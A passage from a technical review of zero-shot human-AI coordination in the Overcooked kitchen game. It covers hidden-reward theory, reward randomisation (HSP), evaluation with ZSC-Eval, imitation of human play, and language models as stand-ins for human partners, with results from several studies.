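
where |A| is the number of actions and Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward in one step. Overcooked has six actions and 20 points for a soup, and Yu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. Keeping the loss below one soup would then require K to be 240,000, with a separate hidden reward for every policy on a grid that fine. Nobody could carry out this construction. Its purpose is to show that a suitable F exists.

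The theorem gives no way to find F without already knowing D. The proof sets the probability of each hidden reward by counting how many people play the matching policy, and a developer who had those counts could train against the policies directly. The theorem therefore replaces the problem of not knowing how future partners will behave with the problem of not knowing how their hidden rewards are distributed.

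Yu and colleagues prefer to vary rewards because they are simpler to specify than policies. They argue that a few features, such as which objects a person handles or which orders they finish, can usually describe human preferences in Overcooked. A short list of feature weights is much easier to vary than a policy, which must specify what to do in every possible state. A few features could plausibly describe a preference for tomatoes, but the theorem does not establish that they are enough. Its proof uses as many rewards as policies, and those rewards may be as complicated as the behaviour they reproduce.

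The exact proportions of partners in the pool may matter less than the theorem suggests. In the matrix, matching the partner's first move is the best policy whenever the pool contains both kinds of partner, whether tomato cooks make up 1% or 99% of it. If partners reveal their preferences quickly and with little loss of reward, a developer mainly needs to include the right kinds of partner. Otherwise, the agent has to act on a guess, and the proportions matter.

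The theorem also depends on the rule for picking an equilibrium, because one hidden reward can have several. If the partner's hidden reward in the matrix is the environment reward, cooking onion together and cooking tomato together are both equilibria. The theorem assumes that the rule picks the one that matches how people play. In practice, the training algorithm determines the equilibrium, and it may settle on onion every time, as it did in Distant Tomato. Varying the rewards therefore does not remove the need to cover different conventions.

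The theorem also covers only partners who do not adapt. It covers a cook who stops adding tomatoes when an onion appears in the pot, because a fixed policy can react to the current state. It does not cover a cook who switches to onions for the rest of the game because the agent spoiled the last two soups, unless the state includes the history of play. It also does not cover a person who learns over several games. Yu and colleagues suggest extending the model to partners who reason about the agent's thinking, but leave this to future work. This matters because people adjust to their partners, and someone who gives way to the agent removes the loss that the argument depends on.

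### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The free function v, which helped to prove the theorem, also makes it hard to infer a partner's reward. Cao and colleagues count n undetermined numbers, one for each state. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In Overcooked, which has six actions, even a complete record of a partner's behavior in every state would leave a sixth of the reward undetermined.

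More recent work has not removed this ambiguity. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method that always returns a single reward, but they state that it is one of many that fit the behaviour and that choosing it requires a criterion beyond the behaviour itself.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the kitchen stays the same and the agent is scored on the environment reward. A cook may carry tomatoes to the pot because they like tomato soup, dislike onions or enjoy the walk. If the cook behaves identically in all three cases, the agent should respond identically. But if the tomatoes are moved next to the pot, the cook who enjoyed the walk may go elsewhere. Cao and colleagues show that such changes can also help an observer, who can recover the reward up to an added constant by watching the same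 person in two sufficiently different environments, provided the person keeps the same reward and acts optimally for that reward plus an entropy bonus.

People often do not act optimally, and this leads to a deeper form of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. A cook who makes only tomato soup might, for example, have any of the following:

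- a love of tomato soup and a planner that pursues it competently
- a hatred of tomato soup and a planner that always chooses the worst option
- no preferences at all and a planner that produces tomato soup regardless.

The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person has no preferences and the planner just repeats the observed behaviour. A realistic account of human biases is probably longer, because it has to specify when each bias applies and how strongly. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account gives another that is about as simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

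More observation would not help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions.

The hidden-utility game makes such an assumption by treating the partner as a competent maximiser of U, which attributes any odd behaviour to what the partner wants. A beginner who has not noticed that onion soup is faster and an expert who dislikes onions are assigned the same hidden reward if they play the same way. In Distant Tomato, some of the volunteers who cooked tomatoes may have been trying to maximise the environment reward and doing it badly, since more than 90% of Yu and colleagues' volunteers had never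 played Overcooked before.

The distinction matters once the agent can influence the partner. A beginner might welcome being steered towards the onions, while the expert would find it annoying. It also matters if the developer wants the agent to serve the partner's preferences, because a reward that only reproduces someone's behaviour would reward their mistakes as if they were preferences. It makes no difference for an agent that only has to score well with a partner whose behaviour is fixed.

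An agent may still be able to help without identifying the reward. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies two agents that share an objective only one of them knows. The other agent, the helper, cannot observe the objective or its values. The paper proves that its learning algorithm converges to optimal policies without identifying the objective. However, the algorithm relies on repeated interaction, and an agent meeting a stranger in Overcooked may have only one 400-step game.

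## Training against partners with randomly drawn rewards

Nobody knows how the hidden rewards of future partners are distributed, so Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), a training method from Yu and colleagues, relies on a guess. The developer lists events that can happen in the game and draws random weights for them. Each set of weights defines the hidden reward of one simulated partner, and the ego agent trains with a pool of these partners.

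### Randomised rewards before HSP

Drawing rewards at random had already helped with a different problem, finding good solutions that ordinary training misses (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*). One of the paper's examples is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. With one set of payoffs, each earns 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the hare earns 3 and the other loses 10.

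Hunting the stag together is best for both, but it is very costly with an unreliable partner, and a partner that has only begun to learn is unreliable. Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a standard learning algorithm finds the stag solution from a random start. With these payoffs, the limit is 16%. Their remedy is to draw all four payoffs at random, train a pair of agents on the altered game, and then test the pair in the original one. After N such draws, the chance that at least one pair has learned to hunt the stag is at least

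1 − 0.6ᴺ

which is over 99% for ten draws. In larger games, they write the reward as a weighted sum of a few events and randomise only the weights.

Tang and colleagues also trained an adaptive agent, using the varied policies that this produced as its partners. In one grid game, two players can catch a monster together or eat apples. The agent played with unfamiliar partners without being told which one it had. With a partner that liked to hunt together, it averaged 20.9 shared catches and 3.3 apples. With one that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 shared catches and 13.6 apples.

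HSP uses the same kind of random weights, but gives the altered reward only to the partner, while the other player keeps the environment reward. In the method of Tang and colleagues, both members of a training pair play under the altered reward.

### How HSP builds its partner pool

The first step is to write the hidden reward as a weighted sum of events:

U(s, a, b) = w₁φ₁(s, a, b) + … + wₘφₘ(s, a, b)

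Here φₖ records whether event k happens when the players take actions a and b in state s, and wₖ is the number of points the partner gets for it. For each event, Yu and colleagues choose a few possible weights and draw one at random. These are some of their options for Distant Tomato, the kitchen where onion soup is the faster way to score:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion | −5, 0, 5 |
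| Picking up a tomato | 0, 10, 20 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Spoiling a soup that could have earned points | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Environment reward (multiplier) | 0, 1 |

The full list has eleven entries and allows 34,992 combinations, of which Yu and colleagues drew 36. On average, half of the partners get nothing from the environment reward, and half get points for ruining soups. The options also favour tomatoes. Two-thirds of partners earn something for picking up a tomato and none loses anything for it, while the gains and losses for onions balance. The list therefore reflects a guess about what future partners will like, even though the draw is random.

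Next, each partner trains with a co-player that maximises the environment reward, as in the hidden-utility game. The co-player affects what the partner learns. For example, a partner that is rewarded only for putting tomatoes in pots has nothing to do once the pots are full, unless someone else serves the soup. When training ends, HSP keeps the partner for the pool.

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so HSP then removes near-duplicates. Let Nₖ(i) be the average number of times event k happens in a game with partner i. The diversity of a set S of partners is

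Σ cₖ |Nₖ(i) − Nₖ(j)|, summed over all pairs i, j in S and all events k

where cₖ is 1 divided by the largest count of event k for any partner. This stops frequent events from swamping rare ones. HSP starts with a random partner and keeps adding whichever one raises the diversity most. Suppose that the only event is picking up a tomato, and that three partners do this 40, 38 and 2 times per game. If the first is already in the set, the second differs from it by 2/40, or 0.05, and the third by 38/40, or 0.95. HSP adds the third.

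This step keeps 18 of the 36 behaviour-preferring partners. Yu and colleagues add 18 more from maximum-entropy training, three copies of each of six agents, so half of the final pool of 36 still plays for the environment reward.

Finally, the ego agent, which has a memory of the game so far, trains with partners drawn at random from this pool. During training, the value function, which estimates future reward, also receives the partner's identity, but the ego agent's policy does not. Because the ego agent maximises the environment reward, it learns to score with partners that have different rewards, and helps them obtain those rewards only when doing so earns points.

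### Results with simulated partners

Yu and colleagues first tested HSP with human proxies in three onion-only kitchens, where it improved little on maximum-entropy training. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP averaged 300.3 and 217.1 points in the two starting positions, compared with 291.7 and 203.4 for maximum-entropy training. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 107.4 and 106.6, slightly less than the 108.8 and 111.1 of maximum-entropy training. The two methods were also close in Coordination Ring. The best scores earlier papers had reported with the same proxies in Counter Circuit were 54.5 and 55.8, so careful implementation of an existing method had done far more for the score than the new partners did.

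Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the proxies, which imitate only a narrow part of human play. They therefore wrote simple programs that strongly favor particular behaviors and used them as partners. "Placement" in the table means putting an ingredient in a pot whenever possible, and "everywhere" means leaving objects all over the counters.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
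|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, onion placement | 334.8 | 330.5 | 323.6 | 376.8 |
| Coordination Ring, onions everywhere | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
| Counter Circuit, dishes everywhere | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato, tomato placement | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, half tomato placement, half delivery | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders, tomato placement | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
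| Many Orders, half tomato placement, half delivery | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

The difference is by far the largest with the tomato partner in Distant Tomato, which has no counterpart in the other pools. Many Orders is a kitchen with three pots where onion, tomato and mixed soups all earn points. Agents trained on the environment reward therefore have reason to use both ingredients there, and the gap is much smaller.

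None of the scripted partners was in HSP's training pool. Yu and colleagues compared event counts and found that in Distant Tomato the scripts were further from their nearest neighbours (1.90 on average) than the pool's own behaviour-preferring partners were (0.70). But the scripts are built around events on HSP's list, such as putting a tomato in a pot, so the results are good evidence that HSP prepares an agent for preferences the developer thought of and much weaker evidence about preferences that nobody listed.

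### Which parts of the pool matter

Yu and colleagues also changed parts of the pool and tested HSP with human proxies again. These scores are averages over the two starting positions.

| Partner pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 filtered behaviour-preferring and 18 maximum-entropy partners (full HSP) | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| All 36 behaviour-preferring partners, no others | 264 | 158 | 97 |
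| All 36 behaviour-preferring and 18 maximum-entropy partners | 260 | 139 | 84 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates harm the ego agent and that the maximum-entropy half helps in the hardest kitchen. However, duplicates alone cannot explain why the third pool scored worse than the second, since both contain the same duplicates and the third also had the maximum-entropy partners. The third pool is 50% larger than the others and may have needed longer training. The comparison also doesn't show which half of the pool matters for a partner with other aims, because the proxies came from people playing in onion-only kitchens.

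Partners with such different habits make training less stable. The learning algorithm adjusts the ego agent after each batch of games, and a small batch may contain mostly one type of partner. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became unstable and failed altogether in three of the five kitchens. Yu and colleagues ran 300 parallel games for every method.

### The study with 60 people

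The human study had two stages and 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. In the first stage, participants played with four agents for as long as they liked and then ranked them by helpfulness. In the second, they played 24 games and tried to score as high as possible. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that were so fast that the human could contribute little.

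Participants could pursue whatever they wanted in the free-play stage, so it is closer to the problem HSP is meant to solve. They clearly preferred HSP in four kitchens, but in Coordination Ring they ranked maximum-entropy training first and HSP second.

In the scoring stage, HSP scored about the same as the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 158 and 155 points in the two positions, compared with 137 and 135 for the next best method, a gain of about one soup per game. In Many Orders, it averaged 382.5 points, compared with about 320 for each of the other methods.

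HSP scored slightly less than fictitious co-play in Distant Tomato, but it was the only agent that helped with tomato soups. It added a tomato correctly 1.41 times on average to pots that already held tomatoes, and spoiled such pots 0.21 times, about half as often as the other agents did.

The two clear gains in score came from habits that help any partner who wants soup. In Counter Circuit, HSP passed onions over the middle counter more often than the other agents did. In Many Orders, it collected 5.64 soups per game from the middle pot, compared with 1.33 to 2.03 for the others. Behaviour-preferring partners may have taught these habits by accident. For instance, a partner rewarded for picking up onions has to put each one down before it can take another, which could leave onions on the counters for the ego agent to use. If so, the drawn rewards helped by creating unfamiliar situations,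 and the gains in score are weak evidence that participants had hidden rewards of their own.

### Turning drawn rewards into a test

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues use behaviour-preferring partners to test agents rather than to train them. Researchers had often tested an agent with partners from the same algorithm that produced its training pool, which makes the test too easy. Each test partner in *ZSC-Eval* receives the environment reward, at either full or one-tenth value, plus weighted rewards for at most three events. In Overcooked, these weights range from −20 to 10.

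A partner with an odd preference can still have a reason to cooperate if it keeps the environment reward. Suppose that a partner loses 20 points whenever it delivers a soup itself. If it got nothing from the environment reward, as half of HSP's partners do, it would have no reason to help get soup delivered. With the environment reward, it still gains when the ego agent delivers, so it has a reason to cook and let the ego agent serve. Wang and colleagues also discard any partner that cannot complete a delivery even with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates and selected up to 30 test partners per kitchen.

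They select partners by the diversity of their best responses. Two partners can behave quite differently and still call for the same response. If one covers the counters with dishes and the other stands in a corner, the ego agent may have to make the soup alone in both cases. Testing it with both would count one skill twice. Wang and colleagues therefore train an approximate best response to each candidate and record its event counts as a list of numbers θᵢ. The diversity of a set is

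det K, where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

For two best responses, the determinant is zero if their event counts are in the same proportions, and grows as the proportions diverge. If the two events are fetching onions and serving soup, responses with counts (1, 0) and (1, 0) give a determinant of 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. The determinant is also zero for any set with more members than there are kinds of event, which limits how many partners it can be used to distinguish. Wang and colleagues search for a set with a high determinant and add an earlier, weaker copy of each partner.

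The score is Best Response Proximity, the ego agent's return with a partner divided by the return of that partner's best response:

J(π, ρ) / J(BR(ρ), ρ)

If the best response to a partner earns 200 points, an agent that earns 100 with that partner scores 0.5. If the best response to a weak partner earns 40, an agent that earns 36 scores 0.9. Average returns would make the second result look worse, although the agent earned almost as much as possible. To combine scores across partners, Wang and colleagues take the mean of the middle half. This makes the result more stable but leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, so an agent that ignores a few unusual preferences might still score almost as well. They also recommend reporting the spread of scores.

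Across nine Overcooked kitchens and three pool sizes, HSP came first in 48% of the rankings and maximum-entropy training in 30%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HSP builds its training pool in much the same way as they build their test partners, so it probably had an advantage. However, their rankings in two kitchens agreed closely with those from human players. All the methods did worse with the more skilled half of the test partners, and a larger pool helped less with that half. Wang and colleagues suggest that existing methods produce too few partners that are both skilled and different from one another.

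### Football

*ZSC-Eval* includes a second game, a scenario from Google Research Football in which three attackers try to score past one defender and a goalkeeper. The hidden rewards weight passing, receiving and shooting, and count each goal once or five times. HSP reached a Best Response Proximity of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88), close to trajectory diversity at 0.81 and to fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training, both at 0.78. Only plain self-play was far behind, at 0.20.

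HSP therefore performed about as well as pools that never vary the reward, even though the test partners' rewards came from a list of events like HSP's. One possible reason is that the weights for three events and the goal reward allow only 54 combinations, all of which still reward the partner for goals. The study was also small, with three training runs per method and six test partners, but it doesn't support the idea that varying rewards helps in cooperative games generally.

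### Choosing events by hand

Random reward shaping is now a common way to build a partner pool, according to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Yu and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their version are that the developer must know the game well enough to choose suitable events and that training the partners takes a lot of computation.

Each new game needs its own list of rewarded events. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), which uses behaviour-preferring partners for testing, could take its Overcooked events from *ZSC-Eval* but had to set new ones for its other game, with weights of −30 or 20 for plating ingredients, washing plates and delivering dishes. None of these partners represents a person who cares about something else, such as keeping the kitchen tidy. Yu and colleagues suggest learning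 the rewards automatically or basing their distribution on human data, and Wang and colleagues suggest having language models write them.

HSP requires more computation than the other methods in the comparison because it trains more agents. It trains 36 behaviour-preferring partners, each with its own co-player, and then discards half of those partners. It also needs six maximum-entropy agents. The other methods filled a pool of the same size from 12 agents.

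### Blocking states instead of listing events

A more recent method avoids both the list and the separate partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give partners a situation to avoid. In its simplest form, the partner's reward is

R(s, a, b) − α if the next state is blocked, and R(s, a, b) otherwise

where α is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. If that state lies on the usual route to the pot, the partner has to learn another way of working. The blocked states come from the agents' own play, so nobody has to list events. A single network can act as all the partners, because it receives the blocked state as an input, and it trains alongside the ego agent. The ego agent spends half its games with this network and half with copies of itself. It maximises the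 environment reward and never learns which state its partner is avoiding.

Some states are essential to the task, and a partner that avoids them is useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much expected return is lost when a state is blocked. If ΔV is this loss, they choose the state with a probability proportional to

exp(−β ΔV)

and raise β from 0 to 1 during training. At first, all states are equally likely. By the end, a state that costs 1 point is about seven times as likely to be blocked as one that costs 3.

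In Counter Circuit, agents from separate runs averaged 168 points together, compared with 107 for fictitious co-play, the next best method. Without the partners that avoid states, the average fell to 38. Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play one-minute games with seven agents in each of five kitchens. State-blocking agents scored highest in every kitchen, and had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Training took about two and a half hours on average, less than fictitious co-play or maximum-entropy training. The developer still has to tune the penalty size and the number of blocked states for each kitchen.

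This method addresses the problem of computation well, but the problem of hidden rewards only partly. The partner has a reward that the ego agent cannot see, but it is always the environment reward with a penalty for reaching certain states. The partner trains with a co-player that has the same penalty, so it never practises with an agent whose reward differs from its own. The rule for choosing states also makes strong preferences less likely. The method learns to block essential states less often, and Kang and colleagues give picking up an ingredient as an example of one. In an onion-only kitchen, this makes partners that refuse to touch onions rare. If tomatoes were available as well, blocking onions would do less harm and such partners might be more common, but Kang and colleagues tested only kitchens with one kind of soup. They also did not compare their method with HSP.

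## Replacing assumed rewards with human data

Developers who draw rewards at random still have to guess how future partners might differ. They can instead record people playing and train a model to copy them, without specifying a reward for the model. If the recorded players avoid onions, the model learns to do the same, whether the players disliked onions or misunderstood the game. Imitation therefore avoids the assumption that the partner shares the environment reward, although the ego agent that trains with the model still maximises that reward.

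### Wrong expectations in competition and in cooperation

Carroll and colleagues argued for using human data in 2019, after agents trained with other agents had done well against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft. They suggested that these agents could cope with unfamiliar humans because the games were competitive. In such games, planning for the worst case guarantees the agent at least the average score it expects.

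In a cooperative game, an agent that expects an optimal partner ρ\* chooses the policy π\* that does best with that partner. The score it expects is then the most it can get:

J(π\*, ρ) ≤ J(π\*, ρ\*) for every partner policy ρ

In the cooperative decision tree described earlier, the agent expected 8 points and got 1. Suppose its other option would have earned 7 with a partner who played well and 3 with one who blundered. If the partner blunders with probability q, the first option earns 8 − 7q on average and the second earns 7 − 4q. The second is better whenever q is above one third, but an agent that assumes an optimal partner always takes the first. In a competitive game, an agent that assumes optimal play misses out only on some extra points it might have won from a careless opponent.

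Carroll and colleagues also give an example from the kitchen. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that needs another onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup. If the person goes for a dish instead, an agent that expects optimal play keeps heading for a dish too, and nobody fetches the onion.

### The first human models in Overcooked

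To test the argument, Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people online to play in the five original kitchens, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each. They split each kitchen's games into two groups and trained a separate model on each group by behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation. The model learns to give high probability to the action the person took, by maximising

Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

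over the recorded situations sₜ and actions aₜ. One model became the ego agent's training partner, and the other became the human proxy for testing.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the human proxy, they struggled to match the score of the imitation model, which was trained without reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the human model did much better than the self-play agents, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup.

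Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than agents trained through self-play (p = 0.01) or population-based training, in which several agents learn together (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy, perhaps because people, unlike the proxy, can learn an agent's habits and work around them.

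The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so these results may come from exposing the ego agent to more situations rather than from the model's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their planning agents, which can handle any situation, showed the same pattern. However, they suggested that self-play might become more viable if one agent trained on many layouts. Later results from Gessler and colleagues, who varied the starting situations, and from Jha and colleagues, who varied the kitchens, make it more plausible that wider exposure explains the benefit. Human data also turned out to be unnecessary for a good score, since fictitious co-play later did better with people than an agent trained with a human model.

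### Players left out of the data

Imitation doesn't require a reward, but the choice of which games to imitate can still depend on the environment reward. Before training their models, Carroll and colleagues discarded pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. In Counter Circuit, the cutoff was 180 points, or nine soups, over about 1,200 time steps. This filter removes people who were confused or idle, but it would also remove a skilled player who had a goal other than making soup.

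Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games from the 60-person study, including games in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these players, knowing their partner was an AI, were trying to find out where it would break. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population-based training remained significant. A person who enjoys testing the agent has a hidden reward, so the analysis left out some of the people for whom the fixed-reward assumption was most clearly false.

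### Filling gaps with near-optimal play

The main objection to imitation is that a small set of recordings covers only a narrow part of human play. An ego agent in training soon does things that nobody did in the recordings, and the model then has little basis for choosing an action. Carroll and colleagues made their models act randomly after three steps in the same position because the models sometimes kept walking into each other. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models scored well below people, which may explain why the agents trained with them did less well there.

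Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, try to make better use of scarce data by assuming that people usually act more like an optimal player than a random one. They train a self-play agent across many kitchens, then use its network as the starting point for the human model and adjust it with recorded games. The model can therefore make soup before it is trained on any human data, and it only has to learn from that data how people differ from a near-optimal player.

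Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human whose settings they had partly fitted to real play. They recorded it playing one game in each of 40 kitchens and used half the games for training. Ordinary imitation scored zero in all five new kitchens, while the models that started from self-play came much closer to the simulated human's score. Yet the two kinds of model predicted the simulated human's actions about equally well. This is possible because people wait in about 55% of time steps, so a model that never delivers a soup can still get many actions right by predicting that the player will wait.

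Agents trained with the improved models scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by small margins. Agents trained with ordinary imitation models did worse than agents trained by self-play, so training with a poor human model can be worse than training without one. Yang and colleagues did not test the agents with real people.

This approach brings back part of the fixed-reward assumption. Yang and colleagues describe the starting network as a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data. If θ stands for the network's weights, Bayes' rule gives

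log p(θ | data) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ, θ) + log p(θ) + constant

The first term grows with every recorded action, but the second, the prior, does not, so the prior has more influence on the model's behaviour when there are fewer recordings. The prior comes from an agent that maximised the environment reward, so a model with only a few recordings of people cooking tomatoes may make onion soup in any situation those recordings do not cover. This prior is reasonable for people who are trying to score but are slow or clumsy, but misleading for people with other aims.

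### Generating many partners from recorded games

Carroll and colleagues' training model also combines everyone's play in a single policy. If half the people in the recordings go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, the model may choose a direction at random each time, which none of them did. Carroll and colleagues suggested training several human models and adding them to the pool, and argued that the models need not be accurate as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour.

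Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, develop this idea in a method called GAMMA. It trains a generative model that can produce many different partners:

1. An encoder reads a recorded game τ and summarises one player's style as a short list of numbers, z.
2. A decoder receives z and the game so far, hₜ, and predicts that player's next action.
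3. To create a training partner, the developer draws a value of z and lets the decoder play. A different z gives a different partner.

This kind of model is called a variational autoencoder. Its standard training objective is to maximise

E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ, z) ] − β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions. In the second term, q(z | τ) is the encoder's distribution over styles for that game, and KL measures how far it is from a standard normal distribution. The second term keeps the styles close enough together that a random draw of z is likely to produce a sensible player. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

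The recorded games can come from people or from simulated partners. Simulated games are easy to generate, so Liang and colleagues also propose training on them and using a small amount of human data to choose which partners to draw. Suppose z is a single number, and players with low values carry onions round the counter while players with high values pass them over it. If the encoder assigns most human games a value near 1, the developer draws values around 1 instead of 0. The ego agent then spends more of its training with partners that play like people.

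In a study with 80 people, GAMMA improved on existing ways of training with simulated partners. The evidence that it improves on ordinary imitation is weaker. In the Multi-strategy Counter kitchen, its lead over an agent trained with an imitation model was not statistically significant (p = 0.426). *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) also learns a compressed description of partners' strategies, but groups the strategies into types and has the agent identify its partner's type during play.

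Biased sampling may fail to represent people with hidden rewards, because the human games change only how often the developer draws each style. The decoder learned the styles themselves from the simulated partners. If all of those partners maximised the environment reward, a person who refuses to touch onions has no close match among them. The encoder will still assign that person a value of z, and the decoder may then produce a partner that uses onions.

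It is also unclear how much human data adds to the best methods that do without it. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent, CECP, with varied partners in varied kitchens and used an imitation model only to test it. CECP still predicted the movements of its human partners better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. On average, the participants it classed as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked. However, the study did not include GAMMA or any other agent trained on human data, so it does not show which approach works better.

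### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models have learned from a large amount of human writing, so they might imitate people without new recordings. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested this in a version of the stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two hunters earn 5 points each for catching the stag together, and a hunter who catches a hare earns 1. The researchers told each model how far both hunters were from the stag and from their nearest hares, and asked which target it would choose. They compared the answers for 15 layouts with existing data from 30 participants and from game theory experts who served as judges.

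The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The participants matched the experts in 79 of 150 comparisons, or 53%, when chance would give about 49%. Their kappa was therefore only 0.07. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58. A smaller Llama model mostly answered "stag" and did poorly.

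Justus and Baber take this as support for using language models as human proxies, but it is better evidence that the models resemble experts. The larger Llama model matched the experts about 80% of the time. Since there are only two choices, it could have matched the participants at most 73% of the time, and would have matched them only about 52% of the time if its disagreements with the experts were unrelated to the participants'.

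Justus and Baber made the models' choices more varied by telling them to be risk-averse or risk-seeking. The choices shifted towards the hare or the stag respectively, and covered a range similar to that of the participants. This is an easy way to create partners with different preferences, but the developer again has to guess which preferences to describe. Justus and Baber also had models move a hunter around the grid, and a visual comparison of selected routes suggested that they resembled those of people in a group of 10 participants. They leave training an agent with these proxies to future work.

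A much larger comparison suggests that the choice of language model matters. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give responses that people approve of. They measured how closely the probability each model gave to a choice tracked what people did.

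| Setting | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| Later rounds of bargaining | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the further training that turns base models into aligned ones pushes them towards what people think one ought to do. This helps them match human behaviour in one-off decisions, where people act more as theory recommends. The match gets worse once players have a history, because people retaliate, return favours and adjust to each other. Telling the aligned models to act selfishly or emotionally did not remove the base models' advantage in bargaining and negotiation. Justus and Baber's first test used single decisions, the kind on which aligned models do best, whereas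 a game of Overcooked involves hundreds of connected decisions. Shapira and colleagues did not test a cooperative game like Overcooked, but their results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot will play as people do.

### Preferences that recordings cannot show

Recordings show what people did in one setting, under one set of instructions. Carroll and colleagues' kitchens had only onions, so their data contains nothing about who would have preferred tomatoes. If a person's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, it includes a term

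w × (number of tomatoes picked up)

In a kitchen without tomatoes, this term is always zero, so every value of w fits the recordings equally well. Recording more games in the same kitchen would not help to estimate w. This may be one reason agents trained with varied rewards gained little when paired with human proxies from onion-only kitchens.

Instructions and payment can also hide preferences that players could act on in the kitchen. Suppose players earn $0.10 per soup, as in Strouse and colleagues' study, and cooking tomatoes would leave them with two fewer soups per game. Only those who value cooking tomatoes at more than $0.20 would do it. A model trained on these games would underestimate how many people might cook tomatoes at home, where nobody pays them per soup.

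Randomly drawn rewards have the opposite weakness. They can produce a partner that strongly prefers tomatoes even if no such person appears in the data, but they don't show how common such people are. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a generative model on behaviour-preferring partners and using human games to decide which partners to draw from it most often. Those games would still have to be played in a kitchen with tomatoes, by people who are free to cook what they like.

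## Inferring a partner's preferences during play

A varied partner pool gives an agent practice with partners that want different things, but the agent still has to work out what each new partner wants, often within one short game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that ego agents with a memory of the game often don't learn to do this without help, even though they could, because a policy that does passably with every partner is easier to learn than one that recognises its partner and adapts.

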